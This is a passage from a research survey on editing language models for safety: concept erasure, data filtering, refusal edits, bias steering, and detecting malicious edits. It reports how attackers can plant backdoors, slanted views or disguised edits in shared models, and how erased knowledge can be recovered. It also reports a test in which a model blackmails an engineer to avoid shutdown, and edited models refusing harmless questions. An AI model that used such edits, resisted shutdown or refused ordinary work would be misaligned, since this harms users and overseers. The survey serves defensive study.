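Here zᵢ is a concept feature, yᵢ is its weight in the token's vector, and δ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose "Harry" has the vector (3, 2), and the Harry Potter feature (1, 0) contributes to it with a weight of 2. With δ = 1, the edit subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (1, 2), which can still represent other Harrys. After a real edit of this kind, Gemma could describe Prince Harry, but its response to a question about the main character in Harry Potter was a request for more context.

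Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts, one at a time. They then fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and tested it again. These are the average accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Concept, after erasure | Concept, after relearning | Similar topics, after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 84.4% | – | 92.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% |
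| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% |

RMU seemed to have erased the concepts completely, but most of the knowledge came back. SNMF with EMBER looked slightly worse at first but regained only about 6 points. It also regained 6 points in the smaller Gemma model, where it started at 37.7% and ended slightly above CRISP with EMBER (42%).

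Every method in the table lowered the model's scores by 11 to 16 points on similar topics, such as other fantasy novels when the concept was Harry Potter. The edits also impaired the model's use of some ordinary words. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama, it still described the scent of a rose normally but got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. EMBER edits only English tokens, so a question in another language might still reach the concept.

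### Has the knowledge gone, or is it hidden?

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) gave an early warning about relearning in their paper *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They took DistilBERT, a small model trained to recognize names in text, and switched off the half of its neurons most associated with place names. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. After two more passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to something similar.

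This doesn't prove that the concept survived the pruning, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and the model could have learned them again from scratch. In another small model, DistilGPT2, switching off random neurons did more damage than switching off the concept neurons, which casts some doubt on how special those neurons were.

A fairer test compares the edited model with one that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by training them from scratch on data filtered so that they would learn little about dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier reviewed some of the flagged ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice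 questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains small additions to a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. Circuit breaking initially did about as well as filtering, but further training undid it, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. A customer could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

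Erasure by the newer methods therefore lasts longer than erasure by the older ones, but nobody has shown that relearning an erased concept takes as long as learning it for the first time. EMBER's relearning test used a small set of paragraphs, a much weaker challenge than 10,000 training steps.

Filtering requires the developer to choose the topic before training starts, so it isn't an edit. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this, and the two defences worked better together than separately. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

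### Replacing dangerous knowledge with false knowledge

Another approach is to use synthetic documents to teach the model something false about the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in addition to filtering. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was radically altered and full of references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last stage of their model's initial training.

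O'Brien and colleagues found that training filtered models on false documents had no convincing advantage over filtering alone, although it seemed to slow relearning slightly. The filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous topics after this training. This was surprising because Anthropic had reported success with the same idea in an earlier proof of concept.

The models may have scored higher without learning real facts. On the original version of the benchmark, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues removed many of the questions that a model could guess this way, but they suspect that biological-sounding text still made the models better at exploiting such patterns.

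They also blame how they produced the documents, which seems the more important explanation. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so two papers on the same virus could contain different errors. Slocum and colleagues avoided this by generating all the documents for a claim from one universe context. Corrupting a whole field this way would require a consistent false account of every important fact in it. Even if that succeeded, honest biologists who used the model would get wrong answers, whereas a model with the knowledge erased would be more likely to fail visibly.

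### Making a model refuse

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, used an edit to make models refuse harmful requests. Their method, DINM, needs only one example, consisting of a harmful question inside an attack prompt, an unsafe answer and a safe answer. It finds the layer where the activations for the two answers differ most:

layer = argmax ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖

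It then performs a value edit by training one feed-forward matrix in that layer to make the safe answer more likely, with a penalty for changing the response to an ordinary request.

The benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts. On variations of the edited example, the average share of safe answers rose from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama 2 7B and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral 7B. DINM makes the edit from a single example, but it also adds an instruction to the end of every request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. Wang and colleagues tested the edit and the instruction separately. The table gives the share of safe answers when both the harmful question and the attack prompt were new.

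| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 48.7% |
| Edit only | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Instruction only | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Both | 77.5% | 93.6% |

The instruction alone did better than the edit alone in both models. The edit still added a good deal, but a developer who read only the headline figures would overestimate its contribution.

DINM's main failure is that edited models also refuse harmless questions. An edited model might apologize and say it has no opinions when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court. Mistral's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, and the edited models tended to repeat themselves. One example of a refusal can't teach a model which questions it should still answer, and the penalty for changing ordinary answers evidently wasn't enough to do so either.

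Wang and colleagues describe the change DINM makes as permanent. They argue that ordinary safety training steers activations around the harmful parts of a model, while DINM alters those parts. As evidence, they used a probe that measured 2.72% less toxicity in the edited weights, but they call the mechanism hypothetical. They didn't fine-tune the edited models to see whether the refusals survived.

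DINM is now useful mainly as a baseline. FiNE-S, a safety version of the neuron editor FiNE from Yang and colleagues, first changes the neurons that differ most between safe and unsafe answers, then makes a second edit aimed at the opening tokens of the safe answer. Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier editors on SafeEdit, with little loss of general ability. Another successor, Steer2Edit, turns a steering vector into a weight change. SafeEdit's attack prompts mostly come from websites and papers from 2023, so a high score on it is weak evidence of resistance to current attacks. An edit aimed at the opening of a refusal might also fail against an attacker who gets the model past its first few words.

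### Reducing gender bias

Bias control adjusts a concept's strength without changing its meaning. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) look for a male-to-female direction in the model's activations and remove it while the model runs.

To find the direction, they show the model a sentence and ask which gender it describes. The model's answer gives each sentence a disparity score:

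s = P(female words) − P(male words)

A score of 1 means that the model assigns all its probability to the female answer, and −1 means that it assigns all of it to the male answer. Cyberey and colleagues subtract the average activation for neutral sentences, then average the activations for each group of sentences, giving more weight to those with stronger scores. They scale each of the two averages to length one, and the difference between them is the gender direction. The method needs no human labels because it groups the sentences by the model's own answers.

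Their overall bias score is the root mean square of s. If three sentences score 0.8, −0.6 and 0, the plain average is only 0.07, because the errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. The root mean square is 0.58, which correctly indicates a large bias.

Removing the direction lowered this score in all eight models tested. It worked best in Mistral-Nemo-12B, where bias fell from 0.65 to 0.02. In Llama 3.1 8B, bias only fell from 0.65 to 0.32.

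A lower score isn't always an improvement, though. Some of the test sentences state the person's gender explicitly, and a confident answer is correct for these. A model that scored zero on them would have lost the ability to infer gender from words such as "she". Cyberey and colleagues define gender bias broadly enough to include these answers, and they say that bias in this sense may or may not be harmful. A developer who wanted to remove only stereotypes would have to score the explicit sentences separately and aim to leave those answers unchanged.

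The method also worked less well on new tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (2025), took the gender direction from one dataset and applied it to another, in which the model fills in pronouns for people such as a surgeon. In Qwen-1.8B, most of the new sentences scored as more female on this direction than the model's answers were, so the edit corrected male bias too little. Making the edit 1.5 times as strong didn't help. Re-centring the activations with a third of the new sentences did help, but a developer can't get such a sample for every use of a model. After re-centring, doubling the edit's normal strength reversed the biases, so sentences that had favoured men now favoured women.

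In a more realistic task, the model guessed the jobs of people with typically female or male names. The edit shrank most of the gaps between the two groups, including those for nurses and doctors. It also made the model more likely to give men vaguer titles such as "healthcare professional".

Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that a line from male to female leaves out non-binary identities, so their edit can't produce the newer definition of "gender" that Niu and colleagues used as an example. Cyberey and colleagues' main experiments also don't measure general ability. *Shifting Perspectives* (2026) has encouraging results on this, since its steering vectors lowered general knowledge scores less than the other three methods tested. They also beat fine-tuning in 12 of 17 bias evaluations.

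### What developers report using

Anthropic reports using something close to a value edit in its released Claude models. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), the company aligns Claude partly through synthetic document fine-tuning. Some of the documents discuss Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Others are stories in which AI systems act on those values.

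One test places the model in a fictional company where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in an experimental model, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. An experiment on the stories alone used a comparison model that had the same conversation training but no stories, so the conversations can't explain the difference.

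OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI systems made no significant difference when a model had to act. Differences between the tests may explain part of this disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treats the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in fiction would. If so, better stories should help in that scenario but could help much less on a coding task.

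Their other experiments suggest why narrow value edits spread so poorly. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model only declined to misbehave lowered misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the values behind the decision, misconduct fell to about 3%. Those explanations seem to provide much of what a model needs to judge new cases.

There seems to be no comparable public report of a released model with ROME-style edits, concept erasure or bias steering, although developers don't disclose everything they do. Data filtering is more common. O'Brien and colleagues list several developers who say they filter harmful material from their training data, but none had described precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

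### Tests for a safety edit

A developer who edits a model to treat a class of chemicals as dangerous would need evidence on three points before relying on the edit.

A test of related concepts has to check that the model is careful with unlisted members of the class and that it still answers questions about household chemicals with similar names, because an edit can improve one while making the other worse. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, training changed a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs as expected, but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept more of those beliefs stable, but the new fact didn't always have much effect on related beliefs.

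**Long reasoning and agent tasks.** A dangerous request may come up halfway through a task, in a file the model has just opened. Slocum and colleagues tested implanted beliefs with tools and with longer reasoning, but on subjects such as baking and gravity. An edit that competes with a user's goal could be harder to maintain.

**Further training.** The edit should survive fine-tuning, both by attackers and by customers adapting the model for ordinary use. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that concept-erasure methods for image generators also pay little attention to whether the concept stays removed after fine-tuning, and concentrate on removing it and preserving other images.

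The table shows how far the main studies of safety uses go.

| Method | Related concepts | Long reasoning or agent tasks | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure with EMBER | Similar topics and general knowledge | No | A few paragraphs about the concept |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Ordinary biology and general knowledge | Only questions with the answer in the prompt | Up to 10,000 steps |
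| DINM | Other harmful requests and general ability | No | No |
| Gender steering | Pronouns and job titles | No | No |
| Anthropic's documents | Alignment tests unlike the documents | Fictional agent scenarios | Anthropic's own reinforcement learning |

Passing a test is also weak evidence that an edit generalizes if the edit was built from similar examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

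The importance of each test depends on who controls the model's weights. A company that keeps its model private can decide what further training to allow and repeat its tests afterwards. Steering is also reasonable for such a company, because users can't switch it off. Once the weights are public, anyone can leave out the steering code or retrain the model, so an edit that fails after a few hundred steps of retraining offers little protection against a determined user.

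## Concept edits as an attack surface

The tools that let a developer make a model safer also work for someone who wants to make it worse. Anyone can download a model with public weights, edit it and upload the result as an improved version. People who build on that version inherit the edit without knowing.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that model editing is a serious safety risk that most people have overlooked. In their main example, someone publishes a model that they claim summarizes news articles unusually well. The claim may be true, but the model also contains edits that favour a political view. A journalist who uses it to polish articles could pass that slant on to millions of readers.

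### The case that editing is dangerous

Editing methods suit attackers for the same reasons they suit developers. Free software implements the main methods, and edits are quick. Once trained for a particular model, MEND can change ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama in under 7 seconds, while MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds. Most of the model's other behaviour stays the same, so users have little reason to suspect an edit.

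Researchers have used model editors to insert bias and false claims, weaken safety training and add backdoors, which are hidden triggers for behaviour the attacker chose. A backdoor in a bank's model could get the attacker's loan applications approved. Grimes and colleagues reported in 2025 that an edit can also tie harmful behaviour to a whole concept instead of a fixed phrase. This is part of a wider move towards concept triggers, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

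Platforms for sharing models make such edits easy to distribute. They don't check whether an uploaded model results from the training its publisher describes, and an attacker can give an edited model a name very close to the original's. Few people know about such edits, so a user who gets a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. When Youssef and colleagues surveyed regulation in early 2025, most of it dealt with risks from training, although the EU's AI Act required protection against deliberate tampering.

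The malicious uses in Youssef and colleagues' survey all come from research papers, so they show what is possible, not how often it happens. The survey also rates as unlikely victims people who fine-tune models, who tend to start from models they trust. But an edit would reach the most products through these people. If they are as careful as Youssef and colleagues assume, the supply-chain threat is smaller than the survey's example suggests.

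### Why not simply fine-tune?

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them, so editing may add little to the danger. Responding to a similar objection, Youssef and colleagues argue that edits are more targeted, so tests for systematic bias may miss them.

Editing saves less data and money than their comparison suggests. They estimate that changing a fact takes one example with ROME or MEMIT, hundreds with LoRA and thousands with full fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues taught a model a new definition by fine-tuning a single layer on it, and the documents that Slocum and colleagues used cost only about $80 per claim, so saving that much won't matter to a determined attacker.

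The argument that malicious edits are hard to notice is stronger. ROME changes at most 1% of a model's parameters and doesn't slow it down, and the malicious edits in BehaviorBench barely affected general test scores. But the damage from an edit varies a lot. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text badly. A single ROME edit raised it from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama 3.2, but from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL. In extreme cases it exceeded a million, which anyone who used the model would notice.

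Long series of edits are harder to hide. Li and colleagues found that even a few dozen edits could compromise a model's safety. Redefinitions might be detected after fewer edits, since Ma and colleagues found that they did more damage than fact edits.

Edits are easier to detect by inspecting the weights than by only talking to the model. ROME and similar methods change a few matrices in a very regular way, and most of the defences researchers have tested rely on this regularity.

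### Detecting and undoing an edit from the weights

Early detectors checked one fact at a time. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), which shares authors with the position paper, trained simple classifiers on a model's activations and output probabilities. The classifiers reliably distinguished edited facts from unedited ones across two models and four editing methods. However, a defender must first suspect particular facts, because nobody can check every fact in a model.

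*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify an edit from the edited weights, without the original model or any information about the edit. Its tracing method, EditScope, learns from 600 edited matrices whose new answers are known. The researchers put each matrix into the model and train the weights around it until a fixed, meaningless input makes the model output the new answer. When given a matrix it hasn't seen, the trained model often outputs the answer that the edit inserted.

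To reverse an edit, they split the edited matrix W′ into simpler matrices of rank one:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular value σ measures the strength of each component, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. An edit has to be strong to override what the model learned earlier, so much of it should be in the first few components. Suppose the original matrix has components of strength 2 and 1, and an edit adds one of strength 10 in an unused direction. Removing the strongest component then restores the original matrix exactly. Real edits overlap with the original components, so recovery is only approximate.

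The table shows how often EditScope named the new answer, and how often the best reversal restored the original model's next token.

| Editor and model | New answer named | Old answer restored | Components removed per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME, Llama 3 | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 62.9% | 10 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
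| MEMIT, Mistral | 66.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

EditScope depends on the editing method making the new answer unnaturally prominent. AlphaEdit does this much less, which is probably why tracing fails on its edits. Those edits can still be reversed to some extent, but in Llama 3 this means discarding more than half of each edited matrix. Reversing ROME edits to Llama 3 required discarding less, and the reversed models did as well as the edited ones on six general tests.

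Removing components can also help to show whether anyone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 components, one after another, and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same text. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 for edited weights and 1.37 for unedited ones. In Llama 3, the gap was smaller (1.84 versus 1.36). These averages don't show how often the test would raise a false alarm. The unedited models were also the original releases, whereas a suspicious upload would probably have had ordinary fine-tuning.

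### Comparing the upload with the original

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the uploaded ones. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show that the difference reveals which subjects the editor changed. ROME's update is Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where k* is the key for the edited name. Multiplying it by C gives

ΔW C = Λk*ᵀ

so every row of the result is a multiple of that key. In the earlier example with two-entry keys, C is the identity matrix and the update has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both are multiples of (1, 0), the key for "publisher". An auditor can compute the keys for a list of candidate names and see which ones match.

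Sun and colleagues tested this on batches of 10 to 100 edits in GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The method found between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects, and it worked as well for AlphaEdit as for MEMIT. To identify the edited question, they then looked for one where the edit had greatly raised the model's confidence in its answer. The right question was among the top 20 candidates at least 94% of the time for MEMIT edits from CounterFact, and between 55% and 90% of the time for edits from ZsRE.

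The list of candidates has to include the right name and question, and the tests compared models that differed only by the edits. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can disguise an update so that its subjects are much harder to find but the edit still works. They designed the disguise to protect personal data that a developer has edited out, but it could also hide a malicious edit.

### Getting the old answers back

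Several defences work because the original knowledge often survives an edit. Holmov and colleagues trained one mask that sets the same small share of an edited matrix's weights to zero, whichever fact was edited. This share ranged from 4.5% to 15.3%, depending on the model and editor. The mask made the original answer more probable than the inserted one for 68% to 82% of new edits.

Their explanation is that ROME and MEMIT add an exaggerated signal, which attention in later layers picks up too strongly. The old fact remains in the model but no longer reaches the output. Cao and colleagues likewise found that much of an edit's effect passes through attention.

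In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) changed the input rather than the weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train 16 vectors that go in front of a question, then tested the vectors on another 1,000 edited facts. Across three models and five editors, the vectors restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of the new facts, compared with 73% for Holmov's mask. A version made of ordinary text restored only 49%, but once someone has found the right text, anyone who can type a question can use it.

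Some of this improvement may not come from undoing edits. The same vectors raised factual recall in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so they seem to help models retrieve facts in general.

Recoverability is a weakness when a developer edits a model to remove private or dangerous information. Someone who knows how to prompt the model may still be able to extract the information, just as erased concepts can return after a little retraining.

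A defender may also want to remove one harmful edit while keeping many useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* by shrinking selected entries within the strongest components. They edited 100 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 and then reversed 50 of them. When the edits were made with ROME, predictions matched the original model's for 76% of the reversed facts and the edited model's for 84% of the others. With MEMIT, these figures fell to 59% and 55%. Editing the 50 facts back with AlphaEdit restored just as many and kept more of the other edits, although Jiang's method usually kept more on ZsRE. Both methods require the defender to know which facts to reverse.

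### Making models harder to edit

Holmov and colleagues also left their mask switched on while ROME made new edits, and the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This is direct evidence that a model can resist editing, but more than a third of the edits still worked. An attacker with the weights could also remove the mask or use another editing method, and the experiment tested neither.

Data filtering offers a different kind of tamper resistance, but the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues resisted only relearning dangerous biology. That result doesn't suggest they would resist a short false claim or a new definition.

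In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues propose models that only someone with a private key can edit safely. An edit without the key would damage the model's general abilities, so it would be useless to an attacker, while the developer could still make corrections. They acknowledge that this may be hard to build and report no experiments.

Fine-tuning a downloaded model may not remove a malicious edit. The position paper cites a backdoor method whose effects survived fine-tuning. But edits aren't guaranteed to survive, since *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) describes the coexistence of editing and fine-tuning as fragile.

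### Checking where a model came from

A cryptographic signature can prove that a file is exactly what a known developer released. This protects people who want the original model, but most people in the threat scenario have deliberately chosen a modified one. A valid signature on the modified version would show who uploaded it, but not what they changed.

Youssef and colleagues want platforms to verify that an uploaded model came from the training its publisher claims. They also suggest badges for publishers who declare their edits. The badges are voluntary, so they would mainly help honest publishers, and an attacker could submit a false declaration. Verification would be much more useful, but it could require the platform to repeat the training, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

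An easier first step would be to compare each upload with the model its publisher says it came from. Platforms often host both, so they could automatically run a test like the one from Sun and colleagues. If a publisher claimed to have trained the whole model on news articles but only a few matrices had changed, the platform would have good reason to investigate. An attacker who combined an edit with fine-tuning would be harder to catch, and nobody has reported how well the test works in that case.

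### Would these defences catch a concept edit?

All the detection and reversal experiments described here tested edits to facts. The closest to a category edit is one of the 15 relations in a second dataset that Youssef and colleagues built for their tracing work. Edits to this relation change the parent group of a species, and one example moves a fungus into a group of bats. Their reversal results combine this relation with the others, so they don't show whether such edits are harder to undo.

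Comparing weights should work for a definition made with ROME or MEMIT, because these editors still tie the change to a name. The auditor's list would have to include common words such as "publisher" as well as people and places. EditScope may have more trouble, because its accuracy fell slightly on the second dataset, which Youssef and colleagues attribute to longer answers, and definitions are longer still. Reversal would also need a stricter test than the next token, since a model could begin the old definition correctly and then switch to the new one. After reversing a redefinition of "publisher", a defender should check that the model once again accepts Victoria University Press as a publisher and rejects the Empire State Building.

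Detecting changes made by training on documents requires other tools, because these changes don't follow the simple formula that makes ROME edits detectable. The adversarial probes from Slocum and colleagues are one candidate, but a defender would need examples of other implanted claims to train them. The probes also tend to miss highly plausible claims, which users are least likely to question.
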